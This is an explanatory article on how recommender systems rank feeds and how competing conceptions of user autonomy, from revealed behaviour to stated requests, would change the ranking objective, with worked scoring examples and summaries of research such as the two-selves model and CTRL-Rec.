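# User autonomy in recommender systems: competing conceptions and how each would change the ranking

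## How a feed is ranked and what respecting autonomy could mean

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items such as posts, videos or products for a particular user. Social media feeds, streaming services, news aggregators and online shops all use one. Unlike a search engine, it usually works without a query, so a list is already there when the user opens the app. Modern recommenders descend from the "collaborative filtering" systems of the 1990s, which looked for patterns across users (people who liked this also liked that). Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) note in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* that the need for filtering has grown with the amount of material available.

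Autonomy, in its most general sense, means governing oneself. Many ethical codes for artificial intelligence call for respect for human autonomy, and software that decides what billions of people see first and next is an obvious place to apply this principle. Writers disagree about what that would involve. The disagreement matters in practice because a ranking algorithm needs a quantity to maximise, and perhaps some limits, and both would change with the idea of autonomy adopted.

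### The four stages of a recommender

In *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) pieced together how the large platforms work from company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. The details differ between companies, but the same four stages recur.

The first stage, moderation, removes items that break the law or the platform's rules, such as hate speech, nudity or copyright infringement. Automated filters do most of this work, typically once for all users, whereas the later stages run separately for each user. The filters let some doubtful items through with a flag that later lowers their position in the feed.

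Candidate generation then cuts the remaining pool, potentially millions of items, to about 500 that might interest the user. On a service built around following, the candidates are mostly new posts from accounts the user follows. Services without following, such as Netflix and Google News, typically select candidates with a smaller version of the ranking model that needs less computation. An item cut at this stage never receives a score, so no later adjustment to the ranking can bring it back.

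In the ranking stage, the system scores each surviving item using a formula called the "value model", then sorts the items by score. On most platforms, the score is based mainly on engagement, meaning observed behaviour such as clicks, likes, shares and watch time. Machine-learning models trained on past engagement predict how likely the user is to engage in each of these ways if shown the item, and the value model takes a weighted sum of the predictions.

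Re-ranking adjusts the list as a whole, because scoring items one at a time can fill the top of a feed with very similar items, such as many posts about one political scandal. Instagram's Explore page therefore ranks successive posts from the same account lower, and YouTube has experimented with a cap on the number of similar videos in any stretch of the list. The top of the resulting list is the slate, the short ordered set of items the user sees at one time. If the platform mixes in targeted advertisements, a different recommender picks them.

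### A scoring formula

Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, a philosophical paper on authenticity and filtering, reproduces a simplified value model from Thorburn and colleagues:

V = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

P stands for probability, and dwell time is how long the user spends looking at the post. The four positive terms are predictions about the user's behaviour, and Brown calls them the core ranking algorithm. The three negative terms are estimates of how likely the post is to come from a fake account, to be low-quality news or to be clickbait. The full ranking algorithm is the sum of all seven terms. The weights are illustrative and don't come from any actual platform.

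Suppose a friend's holiday photograph and a sensational headline are the two candidates for the top of a feed, with the following made-up estimates (dwell time in minutes).

| Term | Weight | Photograph: estimate | Photograph: contribution | Headline: estimate | Headline: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Comment | 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Share | 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
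| Dwell time | 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Fake account | −6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low-quality news | −7 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.70 |
| Clickbait | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | −0.30 |
| Total | | | 1.50 | | 1.70 |

The headline ranks first, although the user is three times as likely to "like" the photograph. Halving the weight on sharing, from 10 to 5, puts the photograph first, with a score of 1.45 to the headline's 1.30, even though the user and the posts are the same.

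Platforms choose the weights in different ways. According to Thorburn and colleagues, Facebook personalises them for each user. Google and LinkedIn have used an algorithm to choose weights that raise a single overriding measure, such as retention (whether users keep coming back). A weight can also be negative, as it may be for a tap on Instagram's "See Fewer Posts Like This". Platforms also have to keep adjusting the weights. If designers enlarge the like button, for example, more people press it, and a like becomes a weaker sign that someone valued the post.

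X (formerly Twitter) has published much of its code, so researchers can study a working system unusually closely. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the 2025 release, roughly 615,000 lines, backwards from the finished timeline. They found the same broad design: about 1,700 candidates, a model that predicts 15 kinds of engagement for each, a weighted sum, and filters before and after the scoring. Multipliers then adjust the sum. For example, under the code's default settings, a reply from an account the viewer does not follow keeps 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56 per cent, of its score.

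The published code lists all 30 weights as zero because X sets the real values elsewhere, so an outsider can learn which behaviours X predicts but not which it rewards. Documentation from the time of the 2023 release did give values. One reply was worth 27 likes, and a reply was worth 150 likes if it drew engagement from whoever had written the original post. X (2026) says that in its May 2026 release, a newer model derived from Grok, the company's language model, makes the predictions. The final score is still a weighted sum, with negative weights for blocking, muting and reporting.

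### Objective, constraint and evaluation criterion

A ranking policy is the rule that turns what is known of a user and the available items into a slate. Write π for the policy, x for that information and s for the slate that π produces from it. A designer's problem then has this general form:

maximise E[V(s, x)] over the possible policies π

subject to D(π) ≤ ε

and afterwards measure M(π)

The first line is the objective, the quantity the policy is designed to maximise. V is the value of a slate, for instance the sum of its items' scores, and E is the expected value, an average over the users and situations the policy is applied to. The second line is a constraint, a limit the policy must stay within even if exceeding it would improve the objective. D measures some unwanted effect, and ε is the most of it the designer will tolerate. M is an evaluation criterion, which is used to judge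 the policy but is not optimised by the ranking.

A recommender needs an objective because it has to rank items by something, even if only the time of posting. Stray and colleagues point out that a rule against promoting false information does not determine which of the remaining stories a news recommender should pick.

Combining an objective with a constraint is familiar from work on fairness. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) keeps the conventional goal of finding the ranking policy with the highest expected utility, but allows only policies whose expected disparity, a measure of how unfairly the ranking allocates exposure among items, stays below a limit δ. In practice, one sets the trade-off between utility and fairness with a weight λ and computes the corresponding δ afterwards.

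Weights and limits can therefore have similar effects, but they treat any single post differently. The minus ten on clickbait in the formula above is a penalty inside the objective, so a post that is certainly clickbait can still reach the top if the user seems likely enough to share it, comment on it and spend a long time looking at it. X's rule against scoring posts more than 48 hours old is a constraint, so it excludes older posts regardless of predicted engagement.

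The choice of evaluation criteria matters because the usual ones are drawn from the same behaviour as the objective. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes the dominant practice as scoring recommenders on click-through rates and similar measures, with behaviour treated as the ground truth for satisfaction. Researchers have to ask users whether they think the recommendations are good and feel confident in their decisions, because clicks don't measure either. A criterion also stops being independent of the system once engineers tune the system to it. If they adjust the weights to raise retention, for example, the system is indirectly optimising for retention.

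The same concern can fill any of these roles. For example, if the concern is users' later regret about the time they spent, a platform could subtract predicted regret from each item's score, reject any policy under which average regret exceeds a set level, or leave the ranking alone and survey users about their regret every quarter. People disagree about which role suits autonomy.

### Autonomy as self-government

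Varshney (2020), in *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems*, takes a working definition of autonomy from biomedical ethics, where respect for autonomy is a basic principle alongside doing good, avoiding harm and justice. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who wrote the field's standard treatise, hold that virtually all theories of autonomy agree on two conditions: liberty (independence from controlling influences) and agency (the capacity for intentional action).

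A person can be free from others' control without acting intentionally, or the reverse. Someone who opens an app to check a message and is still there forty minutes later may have been under nobody's control but have intended very little of what happened. Someone else may search, compare and choose carefully, unaware that a seller has arranged every option on the screen.

In Varshney's view, recommenders often deprive users of liberty through their controlling influence, and often of agency too, because people rarely give informed consent to a service offered on take-it-or-leave-it terms. Both inferences are rather hasty. Friends and critics also influence what people read, but few would call that control. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, treat it as an open question whether recommendations undermine autonomy or are merely the online equivalent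 of word of mouth. The lack of consent to personalised ranking may well wrong a user, but it does not remove her capacity to act, since she still acts intentionally when she taps on a video.

Bonicalzi and colleagues distinguish being autonomous from having a right to be treated as autonomous. A website that tries to trick its visitors violates that right even if they are experienced enough to see through it. People who make a bad decision because of fake news have not governed themselves well on that occasion, but they still have the right. A complaint about a recommender may therefore concern its effect on people's self-government or how the company behind it treats them, and evidence about one does not settle the other.

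Philosophers also disagree about what autonomy consists in. On some accounts, people are autonomous when they act from motives they recognise as their own, which in some versions means desires they also want to have. On others, they are autonomous when they respond to good reasons, which somebody else can judge from outside. On relational accounts, autonomy also depends on whether a person's social setting gives them real opportunities to act. This bears directly on ranking, because the slate is a set of opportunities that somebody else has put together.

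The meaning of "agency" also varies. Varshney uses it to mean the capacity to act intentionally. Stray and colleagues use it to mean people's control over their lives outside the recommender, such as the ability to find work or an education with its help, and reserve "control" for a user's say over the recommender itself.

### A duty not to interfere and a duty to support

Respect for autonomy creates negative and positive obligations. The negative obligation is to leave people free of control by others. The positive obligation is to help them decide for themselves, above all by giving them the information they need. Varshney gives the example of a physician who follows an AI system's treatment advice without telling the patient. The physician breaches the positive obligation even without pressuring the patient.

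The negative duty of non-interference would forbid a platform from, for example, timing a post to catch a user at a weak moment. The positive duty of support would also require measures such as explaining why a post appeared or letting the user change what comes next. A company could fulfil the first duty and neglect the second. The two can also conflict. Stray and colleagues raise the case of a user who asks for dieting videos and whose behaviour suggests an eating disorder. If research shows that such videos harm people with that condition, may the platform override the request, or must it? The negative duty favours showing the videos, while the positive duty might favour withholding them if the disorder prevents the user from governing herself, though that reasoning could justify a good deal of paternalism.

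Any feed has to put something at the top, so it cannot avoid influencing users by staying silent, as a human adviser can. Non-interference in ranking therefore has to mean something more specific than having no effect, and several of the conceptions below are attempts to define it.

### The missing formal definition

When Varshney wrote in 2020, fairness, safety and privacy in AI systems were getting mathematical definitions, and with them standard ways to measure how well a system did. Varshney found "a surprising dearth of formalizations" of autonomy in recommender systems, even though many ethical frameworks included the principle. Engineers cannot maximise, limit or test for a property that nobody has defined. Varshney proposed borrowing questionnaires from psychology, but whether a purely mathematical definition could work without human subjects remained an open question.

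Researchers have since formalised parts of the idea. Micah Carroll and colleagues modelled preferences as something that a system's actions can change. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes maximising a person's estimated well-being subject to limits on inner conflict and later dissatisfaction. Kanwal and Tran call their formalism a sketch, and it leaves open how to measure inner conflict. There is also no single agreed concept of autonomy to formalise. *Safeguarding Autonomy* (Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona, 2025) observes that European regulations often use the word without a shared, precise definition, and that machine-learning practitioners have not yet widely adopted the concept. It identifies the capacity for self-determination as the common core of theories of autonomy, but very different rankings are compatible with that core.

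### Seven conceptions

Seven conceptions of respect for the user's autonomy recur in the literature.

- Serving what users choose means ranking by the preferences that people reveal in their behaviour.
- Serving what users ask for means following the preferences that they state, whether in a setting, a survey answer or a direct request.
- On the reflective conception, the ranking should serve the preferences that people hold or endorse after considering their goals and values.
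- Freedom from manipulation requires that the ranking not steer people by bypassing or exploiting their decision-making.
- A limit on preference change keeps the recommender's own effect on what people want within bounds.
- Keeping options open means that a wide range of items stays within reach of the user's own actions.
- The psychological conception asks whether people experience their use of the system as self-directed.

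## Respecting what users choose: ranking by behaviour

Economists use the term "revealed preference" for a preference inferred from what a person does. Engineers tend to defend ranking by revealed preferences on practical grounds, because behavioural data is plentiful, but there is also a moral case for it.

### The case for deferring to choice

Ranking by behaviour avoids a kind of paternalism. Suppose a woman watches home-renovation videos every night and skips the documentaries that her friends admire. A platform that pushed documentaries at her because it thought they were better for her would be replacing her judgement with its own, on a matter that is entirely her business. If the platform ranks by behaviour, nobody at the company has to decide which videos are more worthwhile, a question it is poorly placed to settle when its users disagree.

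Users also supply behavioural data without extra effort, so someone who never opens a settings page still gets a feed that fits her. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report that people often make little use of the controls that platforms offer, and that surveys reach only a small fraction of users. Their paper, *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, is based on a workshop of platform employees and academics.

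A platform could defer to users' behaviour on either of two views. On the first, behaviour is evidence of what benefits users, because people tend to pick what is good for them. On the second, a choice deserves respect because the person made it, whether or not it benefits her. The second view forbids the platform to block the video she picks, but picking one video is not an instruction to show her ten more like it. The recommender predicts her choices and builds the next slate from that prediction, so she never makes the decision that shapes the ranking. The case for ranking by behaviour therefore depends largely on how reliably behaviour indicates what benefits users.

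### From choices to an objective

A system that deferred strictly to users' choices would rank only by predicted engagement. It would drop the earlier scoring formula's penalties for clickbait and low-quality news, because they are judgements about the post rather than predictions of what the user will do. Without them, the sensational headline scores 2.70 and the photograph 1.50, a much wider lead than before. The system could keep a negative weight on blocking or muting, since those are also choices.

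Designers who rank by behaviour still have to use their own judgement to set the weights, because nothing in a user's behaviour settles how many likes a share is worth. YouTube likewise had to choose between two objectives, both based on behaviour. Cunningham and colleagues recount that in 2012 it stopped maximising clicks and began maximising a mixture of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but retention later rose.

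People use feeds ranked this way more than chronological ones. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, those users spent 20 per cent less time on Facebook and 10 per cent less on Instagram over the next three months. Users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38 per cent fewer posts a day. Several platforms told the workshop that users with chronological feeds also came back less often, and that the difference lasted for months or years. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of predicted engagement, because the ranked feeds also used many other signals and the chronological ones often kept some quality filters. A larger problem is that heavier use shows a benefit only if people use more of what is good for them.

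### A user with two selves

The main formal objection is to inferring what users want from what they do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party guest who has emptied a bowl of crisps almost without noticing. A host who concludes that the guest loves crisps and refills the bowl may be making matters worse, although the same inference about salad would probably be fine. The paper's model assumes a platform that aims to make its users better off and has no interest in advertising revenue, but observes only their behaviour.

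In the model, a user scrolls through items one at a time. An impulsive self ("system 1") reacts to each item immediately. If an item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next without considering whether to leave. Otherwise a forward-looking, reflective self ("system 2") decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place. Four quantities describe the situation:

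- v is the mean value of an item to the reflective self while it still wants more.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could do with the time that one item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the chance that impulse forces the next item. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's "moreishness".

A session has two phases. In the first, the reflective self still wants more, and each item brings a net gain of v − W. After each item, the reflective self has had enough with probability 1 − q, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items and contributes (v − W)/(1 − q) on average.

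After that, only impulse keeps the user scrolling. There is a chance p of at least one extra item, p² of at least two, and so on, which makes the expected number of extra items p + p² + p³ + …, or p/(1 − p). These items give the reflective self nothing and each costs W in lost time. Adding the phases together gives

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

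If the expected utility is negative, the reflective self stays away and both quantities are zero. Suppose W = 1, v = 2 and q = 0.8, so the user wants five items on average, and the platform gradually makes its content more moreish.

| p | Wanted items | Impulsive items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
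| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 (quits) | 0 |

Sessions double in length while the benefit to the user dwindles. At p = 0.9, a visit would last 14 items and give her a utility of −4, so she quits. The platform's figures improve steadily until she suddenly goes "cold turkey". Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the setting with the longest sessions always gives the user a utility of exactly zero.

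Moreish content can still be good for people. Livelier editing might make a science video both harder to stop watching and more worth watching. If v rises with p, say as v = 2 + p, utility climbs from 5 to a peak of about 6.5 at p = 0.55, then falls to zero at about p = 0.9. A platform that avoided everything moreish would miss that gain, while one that maximised session length would raise p beyond the point where utility peaks.

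### Why session data cannot separate better from more compulsive

The formula for session length does not include v, the value of an item. At p = 0, raising v from 2 to 4 triples the user's utility, from 5 to 15, but sessions stay at five items.

The other two parameters, q and p, do affect session length, but in the same way. With v = 4, W = 1, q = 0.8 and p = 0.5, the user wants five items, watches one more on impulse and has a utility of 14. If q and p are swapped, she wants two, watches four more on impulse and has a utility of 2. The average session is six items in both cases. The whole distribution of session lengths is also identical, because both phases follow the same kind of random process and the total is the same whichever of them is longer, so recording more sessions would not help the platform discover which kind of content it has.

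Engagement and utility can diverge even when users don't act on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues show that when the most engaging content is not the most useful, it is either more moreish or it holds the reflective self's interest for longer while giving less value per item. Their example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. They also prove that if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility. Ranking by behaviour may therefore work well for some catalogues, but a platform would need more than session data to know whether its own is one of them.

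Real data may be skewed further towards impulse. Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that fast, emotional reactions are more frequent and more consistent than considered judgements, and so easier to predict. A system trained for predictive accuracy would then learn these reactions best. The argument is plausible, but Lerman offers it as a framework for research and does not measure how large the effect is.

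Users can try to teach the system by ignoring what they don't want. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models what this takes when people decide reflectively whether to open an item but impulsively how long to stay. Suppose a tempting clip holds someone for ten minutes and a useful one for four. Even if she opens every useful clip, an algorithm that maximises viewing time will favour the tempting ones unless she opens fewer than four in ten of them. Each time she refuses one, she gives up some enjoyment now for a better feed later, so the strategy is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead. In the model, users who lack this foresight end up serving the algorithm's objective. A button that lets them register disinterest with a little effort greatly reduces the foresight they need. The claim that choice is effortless therefore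 holds for people whose impulses match their considered wishes, who also have the least to fear from engagement ranking.

### Returning, quitting and paying

A defender of choice can accept all this and reply that the platform has been tracking the wrong choices. Impulse is strongest in the middle of a session. People have more chance to think when they decide whether to reopen an app, delete it or pay for another year. The model supports this reply because the reflective self alone decides whether to visit. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms compare session lengths with the number of people who visit. Longer sessions among fewer visitors point to compulsive content, while growth in both suggests that the content has improved.

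In some platform experiments, ranking for quality reduced use at first but increased it later. Facebook took a random group of users and removed many of the quality terms from their ranking, including the penalty on clickbait. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the group was more active after a month, with about 0.4 per cent more posts viewed, but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as "trashy", watch time fell by 0.5 per cent in three weeks, then recovered and overtook that of the comparison group within three months. A believer in revealed preference could therefore justify penalties on clickbait without appealing to taste, because people eventually use the service more with them in place.

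Looking further ahead doesn't remove the original difficulty, though, if the system still maximises use. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2023) presents an algorithm that suggests breaks to users. It assumes that interest falls as users consume content and recovers when they pause, and it times the breaks to maximise the long-run rate of interactions. In tests with users simulated from two real datasets, it clearly outperformed methods based only on immediate engagement. But under this objective, a user leaving for good counts as a failure even if she is better off for it.

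Paying is perhaps more deliberate than opening an app, but a subscription can renew because the user forgot to cancel, and willingness to pay depends on income. Free services have no payments to observe, so return visits are the most widely available long-run signal.

### Estimating utility from return visits

*System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) proposes using the timing of users' visits to infer what they value on reflection. The method builds on the intuition that a worthwhile session has a lasting effect on how likely someone is to return, while the effect of a merely tempting one fades quickly.

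They express this as a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. The rate at which a user visits at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t − t′)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t − t′))]

The sum runs over her past visits, each at a time t′, and μ is her background rate. Each past visit is expected to directly trigger α₁ extra visits through impulse and α₂ through utility. The impulse effect fades at rate β₁ and the utility effect at the slower rate β₂. In most of the simulations β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1, so after one unit of time the impulse effect has dropped to about 2 per cent of its initial strength and the utility effect to about 37 per cent.

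The content of a session determines its αs. The method describes each item by a list of numbers representing its features, and each user by two such lists, one for what she finds moreish and one for what she finds useful. The better a session's items match a list on average, the larger the corresponding α. Fitting the model to a record of visits and the items seen estimates both of the user's lists, and the recommender then ranks items by their match with the "useful" list alone. The method uses return visits as evidence of utility, not as the objective. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a platform could raise its daily user count with moreish sessions that keep triggering quick returns.

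They prove that under certain conditions only one set of parameters could have produced a given pattern of visits, so those parameters can be recovered from enough data. The two effects must fade at different speeds, the sessions must vary enough to cover every feature, and what the user sees must not depend on the timing of her earlier visits. This last condition is hard to meet because an ordinary recommender revises the feed after each visit.

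The proof separates a fast-fading effect from a slow-fading one, but Agarwal and colleagues assume that the slow effect is utility. A habit that took months to wear off would look like benefit, and they say they do not model long-term addiction. When they set the two decay rates equal in a simulation, the estimates of what the user found moreish and what the user found useful became very inaccurate.

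Agarwal and colleagues ran all of their tests on synthetic data generated by the model itself. Ranking by estimated utility reached the highest score possible, while ranking by a blend of utility and moreishness achieved little more than half of that once the two diverged even slightly. The method needed a lot of data. One experiment used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each for a single simulated user, which would take somebody who opened an app ten times a day about 280 years to produce. They suggest pooling data from users with similar behaviour, which would take less time but treat those users as one person. They expect the method to give better guidance than engagement in aggregate even if the model is only roughly right, and they cite evidence that utility and long-term retention tend to be correlated.

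In later industrial work, *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes data on returns as sparse, delayed and only partly attributable to any recommendation. It therefore rewards behaviours within a session that predict later returns, which brings back the kind of signal that Agarwal and colleagues wanted to avoid. It also counts a user as a success if they go from being active on at most one day a week for two weeks to being active on at least three days a week. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports higher retention in an experiment with 24 million users and presents retention as a source of growth and revenue. Companies can evidently increase return visits, but neither result shows that the people who returned were better off.

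People may also return to a service they wish did not exist. *Strategic Expression, Popularity Traps, and Welfare in Social Media* (2026) summarises an argument by Bursztyn, Handel, Jiménez-Durán and Roth about a "participation trap", in which people join a platform to avoid social exclusion even though using it makes them worse off. They could escape if they all left together. In the two-selves model, the platform has lowered W, because an evening offline is worth less when everyone else is online. The decision to visit can therefore be fully reflective and still be poor evidence that the platform benefits its users.

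### Whether the reflective self is the real one

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's "actual" preferences, while acknowledging that one could instead say she has two inconsistent sets. This choice strongly affects the results. In their model, items watched on impulse are worth nothing, however much she enjoyed them at the time. If an evaluator credited each of those items with 0.5 for the pleasure of the moment, utility in the worked example would be 3 instead of 1 at p = 0.8, and a visit at p = 0.9 would be worth making. With a full credit of 1, the extra items would leave her no worse off on balance, however long the session.

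The case for respecting choice gives a good reason to favour the reflective self. In this model, the impulsive self moves on to the next video without comparing it with anything else or considering whether to leave. If respect is owed to people's decisions, an item that nobody decided to watch has a weak claim to it. But the model also assumes that the reflective self correctly forecasts what a visit will be worth, whereas real reflection can be wrong. A man may disapprove of an evening of comedy clips because he has absorbed the idea that leisure should be productive, when he needed a rest. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) avoids the question of inner selves by treating temptation as an attribute that an item has for a particular user, but this approach still requires deciding which part of the item's appeal counts as value.

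Inferring what users want from their behaviour is difficult whichever self one favours. Session length reflects both selves, so anyone who thinks both count would need a weight for each, which the data does not supply. Users sometimes provide part of the answer themselves. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if more people voluntarily add break reminders to their feeds as a platform increases engagement, the increase probably leaves users worse off. Setting a reminder is very close to making a request, but it is also behaviour, so a consistent believer in revealed preference has to count it alongside the scrolling it interrupts.

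## Respecting what users ask for: stated preferences and control of the ranking

On the conception that puts instructions first, a ranking respects a user's autonomy when it does what she asks. Her instructions are stated preferences, meaning preferences that a person reports when asked or enters in a setting. For example, a user states a preference by typing "no war films, please", but not by watching a video.

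Users can ask for things that their behaviour would not reveal. A user can request long history documentaries although she has never opened one, and a system trained on her viewing would have had little reason to offer them. Giving an instruction is also itself an exercise of self-government. If she spends an hour on celebrity gossip and then asks for less of it, a platform that ranks by viewing time acts on a prediction about her, while one that follows her request accepts her authority over what it shows her. She may be wrong about what she will enjoy, but the mistake is hers and she can withdraw the request. This conception favours the reflective self over the impulsive one, because people seldom set preferences on impulse.

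### Answers, settings and requests

Platforms can collect stated preferences through surveys, settings or requests in ordinary language. With surveys, the platform asks a sample of users a question such as "Do you want to see more posts like this?", trains a model on the replies, and adds the predicted answer to each post's score as another weighted term. The term affects everyone's feed, including the feeds of people who never answer surveys. But the platform writes the question, sets the weight, and guesses the user's answer for almost every post. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) point out in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* that nobody could ask people about every item they encounter. A predicted answer is evidence about the user, as a click is, and may be better evidence of her considered view, but it is not an instruction from her.

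Users can change the ranking directly through settings, some of which control which data the system uses. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, describe many existing controls of this kind as blunt on/off switches. They designed a mock-up of TikTok with sliders for five types of data, including search history and friends' activity, and a control for whether recent or older behaviour should count for more. They found that the 19 people who tried it wanted this kind of influence. Because they tested only a mock-up, the study could not show how the sliders would change a real feed.

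Other settings govern the content itself. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, give users a slider for each of 19 basic human values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as tradition, caring, achievement and novelty. A large language model rates how strongly each post expresses each value, from 0 to 6. The user sets each slider between −1 (show me less) and 1 (show me more), and the score of post i is

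score(i) = w₁v₁(i) + w₂v₂(i) + … + w₁₉v₁₉(i)

where each w is a slider setting and each v a rating. If a user sets tradition to 1 and novelty to −0.5, a post rated 3 for tradition and 4 for novelty scores 3 − 2 = 1. The formula has no engagement term, but the posts come from the user's "For You" feed on X, so X's own ranking has already chosen the pool.

Sliders limit users to the dimensions a designer thought of. A user who wants "posts that are funny but not mean" would have to work out which of the 19 values to move. In ordinary language, users can describe preferences the designer didn't anticipate, but a ranking formula needs a number for every item, so somebody has to turn the description into numbers.

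### Turning a sentence into a score

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, add the request to the usual weighted sum:

score(u, i, r) = base score(u, i) + w_control × v(u, i, r)

In this formula, u is the user, i is the item, and r is the request. The base score is the ordinary ranking score, based mainly on predicted engagement. The new term v estimates how satisfied the user would be with the item, given the request, and w_control sets how much the request counts.

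In the made-up example from the first section, a sensational headline beat a friend's holiday photograph by 1.70 to 1.50. Suppose the user asks for "more from people I know and less outrage", and v is 0.9 for the photograph and 0.1 for the headline. The photograph moves into first place once w_control exceeds 0.25. Below that, the platform takes her request into account, but the headline still ranks first.

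The hard part is calculating v. A language model could judge how well an item fits a request, but asking it about every item would take one query per item for each new request, and a large platform may have billions of items. CTRL-Rec does most of the work in advance:

1. A language model writes requests of ten kinds, among them one-off wishes, lasting preferences and aspirations for personal growth. It bases them on users in MovieLens, a public dataset of film ratings.
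2. A second language model scores how well randomly chosen films match each request. This produced 220,000 training examples.
3. The researchers train two smaller models to imitate those scores. One turns the user and request into a list of numbers, f(u, r), and the other turns the item into a list of the same length, g(i). Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results approximates v.
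4. The system calculates g(i) for the whole catalogue beforehand. When a request arrives, it needs to compute only f(u, r) and do the multiplication.

The last step takes little enough computation that the system can apply requests during candidate generation. A request for history documentaries can therefore add some to the shortlist before the ranking begins.

In their tests, Carroll and colleagues got better results by ranking all the films separately on engagement and on fit with the request, then combining the two ranks. They set w_control at 0.995, but in a large catalogue even a small weight on engagement can decide which of many suitable films the user sees. If the combination is a weighted average, a film that ranks 20th for the request and 40,000th for engagement scores about 220 (lower is better), and loses to one that ranks 60th and 2,000th, which scores about 70.

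The system also has to fill the list even when it has too few suitable items. When it was asked for "movies with a green ogre" and had no viewing history, it returned two *Shrek* films followed by *Kung Fu Panda*, *Jumanji* and *Hook*. It scores items one at a time, so it cannot handle a request about the whole feed, such as half comedies and half documentaries.

Carroll and colleagues tried the method with 19 users of Letterboxd, a site for rating films. Each participant spent eight minutes looking for ideal recommendations with filters for genre and decade, and eight minutes with the same filters plus CTRL-Rec, with the order varied between participants. The recommendations drew on each participant's past ratings. The figures are average answers on a seven-point scale, except in the last two rows.

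| Measure | Filters only | Filters and CTRL-Rec | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over recommendations | 4.4 | 5.4 | Yes |
| Ease of expressing preferences | 3.2 | 6.2 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with recommendations | 4.9 | 5.7 | Yes |
| Effort | 3.4 | 3.6 | No |
| Share of films already watched | 15% | 5% | Yes |
| Share of films "liked" | 14% | 16% | No |

The gain in ease of expression is large, and effort did not detectably increase. The evidence that requests do not reduce engagement is weaker, because 19 people are too few to reveal a modest loss. Letterboxd users are also mostly film enthusiasts, and the experiment asked them to search for films. Someone opening a feed on the bus may have no request in mind.

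### How far stated preferences depart from engagement

Following users' instructions would change the ranking little if people asked for what they already click on. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets the engagement ranking would have shown each person, plus the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants read both sets in a random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

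Overall, participants rated the engagement-ranked tweets slightly higher than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated the political tweets in the engagement feed lower, by 0.18 standard deviations. They also judged that those political tweets expressed far more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Milli and colleagues conclude that the algorithm does not cater to stated preferences, which is fair for politics but too sweeping for the feed as a whole.

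They then assembled a third feed from the ten tweets that each participant had rated highest, which was bound to do well on stated preferences. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, and participants reported feeling happier after reading its tweets. But almost all of the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other political side. The feed contained less hostility towards the participant's own side, but about as much towards the other side.

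This part of the analysis was exploratory, and the feed could draw on only about twenty tweets per person, half of them chosen by the engagement ranking. Participants might have welcomed civil posts from opponents if the pool had contained more of them. If the pattern held on a full-sized platform, it would be a drawback of following users' instructions, but not obviously a loss of autonomy, because a user who asks not to see her opponents' posts has chosen what she reads. People who object are usually worried about democracy or about how well informed she will be in ten years.

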